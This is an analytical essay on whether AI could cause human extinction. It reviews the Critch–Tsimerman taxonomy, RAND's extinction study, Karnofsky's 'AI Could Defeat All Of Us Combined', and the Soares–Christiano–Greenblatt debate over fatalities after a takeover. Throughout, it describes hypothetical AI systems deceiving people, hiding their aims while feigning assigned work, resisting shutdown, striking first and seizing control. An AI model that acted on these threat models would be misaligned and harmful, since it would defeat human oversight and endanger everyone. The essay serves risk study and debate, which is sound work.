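Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, tell a story in which people die without being the target. Companies hand their correspondence to language models by 2026, and humanoid robots become common from 2027. The robots listen patiently and keep secrets, and many people come to think of them as friends. A campaign for robot rights follows, and more and more jurisdictions grant some robots the same legal rights as people. Human politicians promise to follow the advice of AI systems, which are better at finding policies and avoiding scandals, and in some countries AI systems later hold office.

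In 2030, robots enter the workforce as legal persons. They soon do almost every job better than people, and become the main producers and consumers of goods. Stock markets rise on trade between robots, while only the tiny fraction of people who own machines still matter economically. People are also a minority of the electorate. In one region after another, farmland becomes more profitable when it is used for solar panels and other machine infrastructure, and some regions fill with pollution that is toxic only to living things. People protest, but they have neither the money nor the votes to change anything. Some try to regain control by force, and machines kill them as pests. Within a few years of the world abandoning agriculture, most of the remaining people have died of starvation or other side effects.

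The dates are fictional, and the economic step is easier to believe than the political one. The political step would require legislators in many countries to give machines rights and votes while failing to protect their own voters' food supply. The same outcome could happen without robot rights if a few machine owners controlled both the land and the government, but then people would be making the fatal decisions.

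Critch and Tsimerman count a mass death as intentional if it results from a plan to kill even some people. They classify this one as unintentional because nobody involved has the goal of killing humans, but that is hard to reconcile with machines that kill protesters as pests. Starving people usually fight for food, so unless they were already helpless, a scenario in which people starve as a side effect would probably involve some deliberate killing.

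Critch and Tsimerman define "omnicide" as the killing of all or almost all humans. They sort cases into five categories by who intended to kill, and the story illustrates the first category.

| Who intends to kill | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Farming gives way to an economy of machines. |
| States | Automated drone forces answer each border violation with a larger one, until the fighting is worldwide. |
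| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen, hoping that a private vaccine will protect its staff. |
| Individuals | A small group that wants humanity destroyed uses AI assistants. |
| AI itself | An AI system acts in order to kill. |

A scenario that fits several categories goes in the earliest one. The list is logically complete, because either somebody intended to kill or nobody did, but its completeness doesn't show how likely any of the five categories is. It leaves out extinction through falling birth rates, in which nobody kills anyone.

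### Ecosystem collapse

People have driven many species extinct without meaning to. On land they have done it mainly by destroying habitat, as when farmers clear a forest and leave its animals nowhere to feed or breed. In ITPro's *Why risk analysts think AI now poses a serious threat to us*, the AI researcher David Krueger suggests that AI could do something similar to humans if it came to reshape the environment more than they do. The comparison is good evidence that a species can die out because a more powerful one has other uses for its habitat. It is weaker evidence that people could die out this way, because they live in almost every habitat on land and can build shelters and grow food in places where they otherwise couldn't survive.

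Ecosystems could also fail without machines taking over the land. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, mainly covers harm from how societies use AI rather than from the resources AI consumes. One worry is that many applications depend on the same few models, so the same fault can appear in many places. For instance, if fishing fleets around the world relied on one model that overestimated fish stocks, they might exhaust separate fisheries at the same time.

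AI already does some environmental damage. The Nation (2025) reported that the electricity used by US data centres was about 48 per cent more carbon-intensive than the national average, and that three gas plants for a Meta data centre in Louisiana were designed to run for 30 years. These emissions add to climate change but are far from threatening human survival.

Larger effects could come from tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change in the climate or an ecosystem keeps itself going. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, reports an assessment of 16 parts of the climate system that have such thresholds, six of which are likely to tip at 1.5 to 2 °C of warming. Crossing one threshold can trigger the next in a "tipping cascade", and larger and more complex ecosystems seem to collapse faster. In one simple climate model, enough carbon dioxide breaks up the low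 clouds that shade much of the ocean, which adds another 8 °C of warming. If such cascades are real, an economy of machines could cause extreme warming with far fewer than nine doublings of energy use.

Kemp says "we do not know" whether ecological breakdown could end humanity, and he thinks the same is true of every other suspected cause of extinction. He takes the possibility seriously, partly because global warming probably played a central role in each of the Earth's past mass extinctions, and one study suggests that 5.2 °C of warming would be enough to cause another. But a mass extinction need not include humans. Kemp also thinks it unlikely that human activity could wipe out all life, and he reports that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged in 2009 that people had virtually no chance of setting off a runaway greenhouse effect like that of Venus.

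Kemp criticises two philosophers who are more confident that people would survive. Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at one in a thousand, and William MacAskill found it hard to see how even extreme warming could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation. Kemp thinks they answered easier questions. Ord asked whether the whole Earth would become uninhabitable, and MacAskill asked whether large-scale farming would become impossible, but societies can collapse while farming is still physically possible.

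Kemp doesn't think that any single hazard is likely to kill everyone, and he thinks much depends on the condition of the society it strikes. The Mayan city of Caracol came through one drought with few signs of trouble, but suffered a lasting crisis during a similar drought after war and inequality had weakened it. So his extinction scenario is a chain of disasters. In it, the world has warmed by 4 °C by 2075, partly because machine learning has used so much energy. A NATO-led programme sprays particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, which worsens international tensions. A nuclear war then stops the spraying, and temperatures rise quickly. The survivors have no easily accessible fossil fuels with which to rebuild. They face depleted fisheries, new diseases and an escaped smallpox strain, and the last of them dies near Dunedin, New Zealand.

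This counts against the idea that ecological damage from AI would be enough to kill everyone. If human industry ruins the ecosystems its workers depend on, it shrinks, and the pressure on those ecosystems eases. But machines that did not depend on those ecosystems could keep expanding through the collapse, so the human survivors might never get the chance to recover.

### From famine to extinction

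A famine far worse than any in history could still leave humanity a long way from extinction. If 99.9 per cent of eight billion people starved, eight million would be left, which is probably more than lived on Earth before farming began. Some survivors could fish, keep animals on land too steep or dark for solar panels, or live on stored food. Critch and Tsimerman's story ends with most of the remaining people dying and does not explain how the rest would die.

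A side effect would have to reach everywhere to kill the last scattered groups. Losing farmland would not be enough as long as some wild food remained. Waste heat spreads around the whole planet, but at 12 °C of average warming people could probably still live near the poles or on high ground. It would take about twelve doublings to remove those refuges. Pollution could remove them sooner if it spread through the air or sea and machines had no reason to limit it. Small groups are also vulnerable to epidemics and bad seasons that a large population would survive, so a few million people in isolated bands might dwindle over generations. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, concluded in 2025 that extinction would be immensely challenging for AI to bring about, though they did not rule it out.

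Irreversible collapse would take much less than extinction. If machines kept using the good land, the survivors and their descendants would have nowhere to rebuild a civilisation, even over thousands of years.

### Versions with no single AI in charge

None of these routes requires a single AI with a single objective. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues used the term "gradual disempowerment" for a process in which humanity slowly loses control over the economy, politics and culture. Companies now need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to give some weight to what ordinary people want. If AI does the work and the fighting, and taxes on AI companies fund the state, companies and governments have less reason to do so, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. The losses also reinforce each other, because people who matter less to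 the economy have less political influence to protect themselves.

Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* says that extinction could come quickly, through a rogue AI, or more gradually, through this process, and that it could be more likely than not. The argument is stronger for permanent disempowerment than for extinction, since those who held power might continue to provide for everyone else.

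In Critch's earlier "production web", which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes among its forecasting scenarios, competition could have the same effect as an unbounded objective. Companies automate their management one after another, because those that wait for human managers to decide lose business to faster rivals. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another. Shareholders see profits rising but can no longer follow what the companies are doing, and any company that slowed down would be replaced by another. Eventually, the web uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as arable land and drinking water. An engineer who inspected each system might find nothing wrong with its objective, which would only be to run its own business well.

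This is why some researchers have turned to ecology, which studies how populations grow at one another's expense without planning to. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of risk from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems. Such indicators are useful if the danger comes from the number of AI systems and how they interact, which testing one model at a time would miss.

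*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models a population of AI agents that attack computer systems, use captured resources to add to their numbers, and lose members to defenders. Whether the population grows depends on how capable each agent is and, if the agents collaborate, also on how many there are. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that defenders remove 10 per cent of the agents each week, and that each agent's weekly chance of adding a new one is 0.1 per cent multiplied by the size of the population. Fifty agents would add 5 per cent a week, so the population would shrink, while 200 would add 20 per cent, so it would grow. The tipping point is 100 agents, and a population can cross it without any agent becoming more capable. The paper therefore proposes releasing agents in gradually larger numbers while testing how their joint abilities grow. Because the model concerns populations of software,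 it is relevant to whether people could lose control, but not directly to food or climate.

In a classic 1934 experiment on competition, the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in a flask with one food supply, and one species died out. Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, an essay written with the AI model Claude, applies this result to humans and AIs competing for land. He expects the competition to be temporary, because AIs will find much better sources of energy in space and may leave most of the Earth to people. Even if he is right about the long run, machines would have to build their first space industry with resources from Earth, and people could die in a temporary food shortage.

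Competition between AI systems would be harder to control if the systems began to evolve, with the variants that copied themselves best becoming the most common. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry have warned of this danger. Boudry, a critic, agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thought they had overstated how close it was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) replied by appealing to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off affordable protection against serious harm. That principle is a reason to take precautions, but it doesn't show how close the danger is.

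### Would people let it happen?

The most obvious objection is that people would see this happening. Food would become expensive long before it ran out. Governments already subsidise farmers, restrict building on farmland and keep grain reserves, and rulers have often fallen when people could not afford bread. Growth might also stop for more ordinary reasons. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, consider nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. *The Industrial Explosion* also accepts that people may choose to stop industry expanding beyond a certain point.

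These are strong reasons to doubt that a society would let itself starve while people still hold power. They are weaker if people have already lost control, because laws and elections help people only if they can enforce the results. Rivalry could also slow governments that are still in control. Davidson and Hadshar expect states to compete for the military technology that rapid industrial growth would bring, so a government might fear falling behind if it restrained its own industry.

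Rapid growth could also leave governments too little time to respond. If solar farms doubled in area every year, they would cover only about 6 per cent of the world's cropland four years before they covered all of it. A government that reacted to the first sharp rise in food prices might have two or three years to pass a law and enforce it against the most powerful companies in the world. At the growth rates most economists expect, it would have many decades.

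People could also adapt by giving up farming and, if the climate became too hot, living in cooled buildings. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so the whole population needs about 0.8 terawatts of food energy. Even if factories turned only 5 per cent of their electricity into food, they could feed everyone with 16 terawatts, which is less than the world's total energy use today. After nine doublings of energy use, this would be about one part in 600 of the total. An economy big enough to destroy farming by accident could therefore feed everyone without farms, if whoever controlled its energy were willing to spare that much.

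## Could an AI that meant to kill everyone succeed?

Side effects might never reach the last scattered groups of people, but an AI that was trying to kill everyone could go looking for them. Such an AI would need a reason to kill and a way to do it before anyone could stop it.

### Reasons without hatred

An AI that felt nothing toward people could still have three reasons to act against them. People could switch it off, they use land and energy that it could use, and they could build a rival AI with a different objective. All three are cases of instrumental convergence. The possibilities of being switched off and facing a rival depend on what people might do, so they apply even to an AI that needs few resources.

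Fear could make conflict more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that people could stop a misaligned AI only before it became superintelligent. People might then fear that the AI was about to become too powerful to stop, while the AI expected them to shut it down. Both might have reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each side values lasting peace at 10, striking first at 6 and being struck first at 0. If a side thinks the other will attack with probability q, the expected value of waiting is 10 × (1 − q), so striking first is better when q is above 0.4. Preparations for defence can look like preparations for attack, so q could rise above 0.4 even if neither side wanted a conflict.

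These are reasons to disarm people, which need not involve killing them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that even a misaligned AI with vastly superior strength would not necessarily cause a catastrophe, because it might, for example, have to compete with other AIs for what people produce.

### RAND's search for a way to do it

In 2025, the RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in which they left motive aside and asked whether an AI could cause human extinction if it tried. Vermeer describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They tried to refute it by working out how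 an AI might exploit nuclear weapons, pathogens or the climate, and they counted a scenario as extinction only if every human being died.

They found no plausible way for an AI to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, they expected some people to survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

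The team was less sure about pandemics. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Communities would also isolate themselves, so the AI would have to find and kill the survivors in some other way. According to the report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team could not determine whether a pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but did not rule it out.

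Speeding up ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But the team concluded that deliberately releasing enough of certain much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. They called this "a true extinction threat" and said it might refute their hypothesis, although they could not say what AI would contribute to it. So the study is less reassuring than its best-known conclusion, that killing everyone would be immensely challenging.

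An AI would need four things to succeed in any of these scenarios:

- an objective that led it to seek human extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

Vermeer thinks an AI that lacked any one of them would fail, but that somebody might plausibly build one with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The report adds that an attacker could combine methods, so no single method would have to kill nearly everybody. Vermeer still opposes halting AI development, because people would lose its benefits. He recommends safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance.

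### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied that RAND had the order of events wrong, because an AI that had already taken control could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in a territory before they take control of it. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population.

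This changes what RAND's four requirements demand.

| Requirement | While people are in control | After they have permanently lost control |
|---|---|---|
| An objective that calls for extinction | Needed | Still needed |
| Control of physical systems | The AI has to seize them | It has them, or has time to build them |
| Persuasion and concealment | Needed until people can no longer stop it | Mostly unnecessary |
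| Running without human maintainers | Needed before society collapses | Needed eventually, with time to prepare |

The reply is convincing about the last three rows. It does not show that an AI would want people dead once they were no longer a threat, and by then two of the three reasons for acting against them would have largely disappeared. It also depends on the AI keeping control. The Dutch surrendered to an army that could occupy their country, and the occupation ended within five years. An AI without soldiers or robots would need people to enforce its orders, and those people could change sides.

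RAND's choice of scenarios also leaves out industrial side effects. Vermeer writes that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. For the climate scenario, the report's reason is that releasing so much gas would require hiding it from people, who would otherwise intervene. That reasoning is sound as long as people have the power to intervene, but it doesn't apply to an economy of machines that overheats the planet or takes over its farmland after people have lost that power.

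RAND's list also omits technology that nobody has invented yet. In 1900, a panel listing ways to destroy a city would not have included nuclear weapons, however careful it was. The political scientist James Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They are right that RAND's list cannot be complete, but that is no evidence that a deadlier method exists, or that an AI could find and build it in time. People who already expect a superintelligence to make such discoveries will learn little from RAND's study, and the gap in its list gives doubters no new reason to agree with them.

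### Winning by numbers

An AI might not need new inventions or superhuman intelligence to succeed. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs with roughly human abilities could win through numbers alone. He assumed that they would coordinate to overthrow humanity and asked what would happen next.

His argument starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. He supposes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ arithmetical operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing used for training could then run a copy for

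10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. Its developer could instead run 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could also look for ways to run more copies on each computer.

The figure for running a copy is reasonable, judging by today's language models. They use roughly two operations per active parameter (an adjustable number inside the network) for each fragment of text, so a model with a trillion active parameters producing 50 fragments a second would use 10¹⁴ operations per second.

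By January 2026, companies had bought AI chips with a combined capacity of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at peak, so the whole stock could run about 150 million of Karnofsky's copies at once. Chips seldom reach their peak, and at a third of that speed the stock could run about 50 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. Another year of such growth would raise the lower figure to 150 million.

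The computing needed for training is a bigger problem for Karnofsky's numbers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts the computing available to Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s. Even 2.5 million H100s would take more than 12 years to perform 10³⁰ operations. If human-level AI needed only a thousandth as much training, a developer could build it far sooner, but the computing used for training could then run only 300,000 copies for a year. Running more would require hardware built for other purposes. Karnofsky's total is therefore plausible for the world as a whole, but no single laboratory could have reached it at the start of 2026.

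### Unplugging the copies

People could try to switch the computers off. The world's AI chips need more than 10 gigawatts, about twice as much power as New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That is about 67 watts for each of 150 million copies. Running ten million copies would take 670 megawatts, about two-thirds of the output of a large nuclear reactor, and would be very hard to hide, but a small data centre could run ten thousand on less than one megawatt without attracting attention.

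Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five companies held 71 per cent of AI computing at the end of 2025, so a few companies could shut down most of it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a shutdown switch stops only the components people know about. Someone also has to notice the danger, find the AI's other copies and keep essential services running.

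Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to behave well while their numbers grow, just as rebels avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. Meanwhile, they could use money or deception to get people to rent servers for them, or pretend to be doing their assigned work. He thinks a balance of power between companies or governments would not help, because all their AIs might join the same side. Much of the argument depends on that assumption, but even the agents in the Hugging Face incident obstructed one another, and they had far more in common than AIs from competing companies would.

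To test how officials might respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, RAND ran an exercise four times in which participants advised the US president during such an attack (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). The participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible because it had already spread so widely. The scenario stipulated that spread, so the exercise is evidence of poor preparation, not of what an AI could do. Another RAND paper, discussed in *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, gives a more optimistic view of whether practical safeguards could protect infrastructure, even from a superintelligence.

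### Too few bodies

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) count millions of robots in use, including drones and self-driving cars, and warn that an attacker might be able to take control of many of them with a single software update. But even ten million robots would be only one for every 500 people of working age. Most are also built for narrow jobs. A delivery drone, for example, cannot repair a power station. If the number of robots doubled every year, as Forethought thinks it could at first, it would take about nine years to grow from ten million to the size of the human workforce.

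Until then, AIs would depend on people for most physical work. Karnofsky expects them to recruit helpers with money, threats, deception or promises of good treatment after a takeover. People often do paid work without knowing its ultimate purpose, so many might help unwittingly. It would be harder to keep millions of people running mines and power stations during an open attack on humanity.

### What intelligence cannot do alone

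A much cleverer AI might need fewer helpers and less time. But in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) argues that having to do experiments to gain new knowledge would limit its speed. Archimedes was brilliant but could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked the mathematics and measurements that later generations produced. A superintelligence would likewise start with the knowledge of its time.

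Luuk models research as a search through ideas, some productive and most useless. An agent has a probability β of going straight to the best idea, and otherwise picks at random. If a share r of the ideas is productive, its chance of picking a productive one is

β + (1 − β) × r.

If one idea in a hundred is productive, an agent with a β of 0.9 succeeds 90.1 per cent of the time and one with a β of 0.1 succeeds 10.9 per cent of the time, so the cleverer agent is about eight times as fast. This advantage grows as productive ideas become rarer, but it never exceeds nine times, the ratio of the two values of β. Both agents also have to wait for each test to finish. In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose the best idea needed 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, but 902 when each test took 100 times as long.

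Compulsory approvals reduce the advantage further. In the simulated digital setting, they cut it from 8.6 times to 2.8, though the cleverer agent still finished first. Its advantage shrank because it wasted little time on bad ideas, so waiting for approvals took up a larger share of its time.

The ceiling of nine depends on Luuk's assumption that the ordinary agent goes straight to the best idea once in ten attempts. If it did so once in a thousand, the ceiling would be 900. The simulated agent also tests one idea at a time, while a large population of AIs could test many at once if it had enough laboratories. Luuk does not present the simulation as a model of real AI systems, and accepts that the argument is much weaker for software, where experiments can take seconds. Luuk proposes requiring physical keys or several people's approval for critical actions, but companies have a commercial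 incentive to remove such delays.

Other researchers also doubt that intelligence confers unlimited power. Toby Ord writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that even an optimal reasoner would need experiments, could lose a sufficiently unequal game, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) notes, for example, that no amount of computing can predict exactly who will commit a crime and when without data that nobody has. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) agrees that superintelligence would not be omnipotent, but considers AI unlikely to level off near human ability. An AI could defeat people without being omnipotent if it were sufficiently better than they are at the things that decide the contest.

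These limits most weaken the scenario in which one superintelligence invents a weapon and kills everyone within days. They matter less to Karnofsky's argument, which needs no new science and allows the AIs to wait. The main obstacle in his argument is the AIs' dependence on human labour. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, records one sceptic's view that superintelligence will arrive before machines can sustain themselves. If so, an AI that destroyed civilisation would stop running too, and some people would survive.

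If an AI attacked while it still depended on human workers, that dependence would protect people. An AI that understood this would have reason to cooperate until robots could run the mines, power stations and chip factories, and companies would have commercial reasons to build those robots. But waiting would be risky for the AI, since people might discover its aims, retrain it or build a rival.

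## Would a dominant AI leave some humans alive?

Once robots could run the mines and power stations, an AI that had taken control would no longer need people, who by then would be unable to stop it. Whether anyone survived would depend on how much the AI would have to give up to spare them, and on whether its objective gave it any reason to do so. Much of the debate goes back to a 2023 online exchange among researchers who all thought a takeover would be a disaster but disagreed about how many people it would kill.

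### Why indifference could be enough

Nate Soares of MIRI wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) for people who expect that an AI indifferent to humans would leave them alone. He assumes that the AI's goals are unrelated to human welfare and that it could achieve them better with more resources. Living things contain chemical energy, so the AI could burn them to speed up its other projects slightly. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that a square metre of living matter holds about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to the same area in a day.

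That is roughly right for land, but it is very little by the standards of the solar system. All the living things on Earth contain about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 50 millionths of a second. Soares replies that an indifferent AI could use both sources, and would burn the forests as long as they yielded more energy than it took to collect them, however much was available elsewhere.

An AI might also have reason to take the Sun. *On Eating the Sun* points out that it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth. An AI might surround it with a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures a star's light. Soares expects the living world to freeze as a result, though a swarm inside the Earth's orbit would give off its waste heat as infrared radiation, which might keep the planet warm. Crops would still die in the dark. Epoch AI's *The missing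 half of AI futurism debates* questions forecasts that such technology would arrive within a few years of AI taking over AI research, and calls for more thought about what building a Dyson sphere would involve.

Soares also mentions the danger that surviving humans would build a rival AI, and thinks killing them would be easier for the dominant AI than monitoring them indefinitely.

### The sunlight sum

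The AI could leave a gap in its Dyson sphere so that sunlight still reached the Earth. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of area πr², where r is its radius. By the time sunlight reaches the Earth's distance, d, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth's share is therefore

πr² ÷ 4πd² = r² ÷ 4d².

Earth has a radius of 6,371 kilometres and is 149.6 million kilometres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or about one part in 2.2 billion.

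Some opponents of AI regulation conclude that a superintelligence would not bother to take the tiny share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky replied in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, he writes, and Arnault will not give someone $77 just because he is rich. He could easily do so if he wanted to, but his wishes would then explain the gift much better than the size of his fortune would. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that cared about people could keep them alive even in a much smaller solar system, since everyone's bodies together need only about one part in 480 trillion of the Sun's output.

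The reply works against an argument from size alone, but it assumes the AI has a use for all that sunlight. Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect this. If an AI escaped to the woods and lived off one solar panel, its developer would count it as a failure and build a more ambitious one. And if training gave an AI a hundred unplanned preferences, at least one would probably be unbounded. But one of those preferences might also be about people.

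### What a slight preference could do

Paul Christiano gave Soares a similar answer in the comments below the 2023 post. He estimated that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Most of the gain would come from speed, since industry growing as fast as possible would make the Earth unlivable for humans. He guessed that keeping it livable would delay the AI by more like a month than a year.

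Delay matters to an AI that wants to spread through the universe because cosmic expansion keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach. If those losses were spread evenly over ten billion years, a month's delay would lose about one part in 120 billion of what the AI could otherwise have reached, a fraction within Christiano's range.

When sparing humans would take so few resources, even a very weak preference could decide whether an AI does it. A trillionth of the world's annual output is about $100, and Christiano observed that people would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, helping aliens or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI wouldn't care at all about the civilisation that created it. However, a slight preference against people would be just as decisive.

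"Slight" can be misleading here, because even a tiny share of the resources involved is enormous. One part in 120 billion of ten billion galaxies is a twelfth of a galaxy, or billions of stars. If the AI valued each extra star as much as the last, it would spare people only if it valued their survival more than all those stars. A much weaker preference would be enough if each extra star mattered less to the AI the more it had, as extra money does to people.

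A reader's comment on Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) illustrates how such a preference might work. The imagined AI loses one point for every person it kills, and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses and ten for each star it gives to people. It would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people. However, it would never give those people a star of their own, so they would survive but remain permanently disempowered.

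Christiano did not find this very reassuring. He put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 per cent, and thought the most likely cause was conflict between powerful AI systems. Saving a few days would gain AIs as a whole almost nothing, but it could decide which of them won a war, so they might seize whatever people needed. Weak AIs might also kill many people during the takeover, to carry out threats or because they had no other way to make themselves safe. Or an AI might want something specific that conflicted with human survival, such as to turn the Earth into a data centre or to expand without delay. He thought pure indifference was less likely to kill people than any of these.

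### The dispute over "everyone dies"

Soares replied that he had not thought much about these possibilities because he cared mainly about what would happen to the universe. He did not expect long wars between AIs, since he thought a single system could gain a decisive lead. He thought an AI was moderately likely to care slightly about something resembling humans. But he expected it to replace humans with a version it liked better, much as people who love nature might still redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals. He counted replacing humans this way as killing us. He also thought an AI might save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, and he did not rule out a small future for humanity on "a spare asteroid-turned-computer".

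Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, objected that the public was hearing something different, because Yudkowsky had been saying on podcasts that everyone would almost certainly be killed. Most people care far more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies, so if the claim was false, it would frighten them into supporting a cause they might otherwise care less about. Shulman compared it to climate activists claiming that missing the next emissions target would soon kill everyone.

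Soares answered that his post was only about what a completely indifferent AI would do, and he added a statement at the top saying so. He denied misleading anyone, saying that every future he found plausible for humanity included something he would call death. He agreed that saying "humanity will die" would be wrong if he meant that people would be confined to the solar system, but he thought that outcome unlikely.

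The clarification partly answers Shulman's charge by making the claim conditional. But "everyone dies" follows only if the AI is very unlikely to care about humans, and the post doesn't argue for that in any depth. Soares believes making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

His argument about rivals is weaker. Shulman pointed out that several superintelligent police for every human would use little energy compared with the people they guarded. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from humanity using less than a trillionth of its resources. Killing people to prevent a rival therefore makes most sense for an AI whose control is still insecure.

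### Estimates of deaths after a takeover

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave his own estimates in the same discussion, later revised them in an edit, and published a fuller analysis in September 2025. All of them assume that misaligned AIs have already taken control.

| Estimate | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | About 50% chance of billions of deaths | Not given |
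| Greenblatt, first comment | 50% chance that more than 99% of people die | 33% |
| Greenblatt, after editing the comment | 40% chance that more than half die, and 20% that more than 99% do | Not given |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | About half of all people die, on average | About 25% |

The edited comment implies that the chance of extinction is no more than 20 per cent, so the 2025 figure is slightly higher. Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. He counts people as dead if an AI alters their minds without their consent, so drastically that they become someone else.

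Industrial expansion accounts for most of the risk of extinction in the 2025 notes. Greenblatt thinks an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive in about 85 per cent of cases, either because it cared about them or because somebody else would compensate it for doing so. He thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough, which leaves roughly a 70 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the AI has such a motive and that it is enough. After adjusting for AIs with stronger motives and AIs that don't want rapid growth, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people at 25 per cent, and the chance that it kills everyone at 15 per cent. The takeover itself adds about 5 percentage points to the chance of extinction, and AIs that actively want to kill or transform people add about 4.

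A small motive to spare people might not be enough if the AI is impatient. An AI that values an outcome half as much for each year it is delayed would lose almost 6 per cent of what it values by waiting a month, which is far more than a billionth. Competing AIs might be unable to agree to slow down, even if they would all prefer to spare people. An AI might also never get round to sparing people, just as large organisations often neglect small tasks unrelated to their main business.

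The reader who proposed the star example accepts the argument's structure but thinks the chance that an AI would care even slightly is only 10 to 15 per cent. If we use 12 per cent instead of 85 per cent, the chance that a small motive saves people falls from about 70 per cent to about 10 per cent. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from this one estimate of whether an AI would care, which no experiment has measured.

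Much of the remaining hope that humans would survive, including some of Greenblatt's, depends on the AI bargaining with outsiders such as aliens. An AI might keep people alive because it expected to meet aliens who would give it something in return. More speculatively, it might take part in "acausal trade", in which parties that can never communicate keep a bargain because each can predict what the other would do. Soares finds such ideas unconvincing, and Greenblatt wrote in 2023 that it would be "totally insane" to depend on them.

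### Caring in the right way

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, with online answers to common objections. One answer, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, accepts for the sake of argument that an AI might devote a millionth or a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". They argue that the AI could still interpret that phrase in many ways and that its other preferences would distort the result. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or impose the values of the 2020s forever. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They think very few of the possible ways of caring about people are the right ones.

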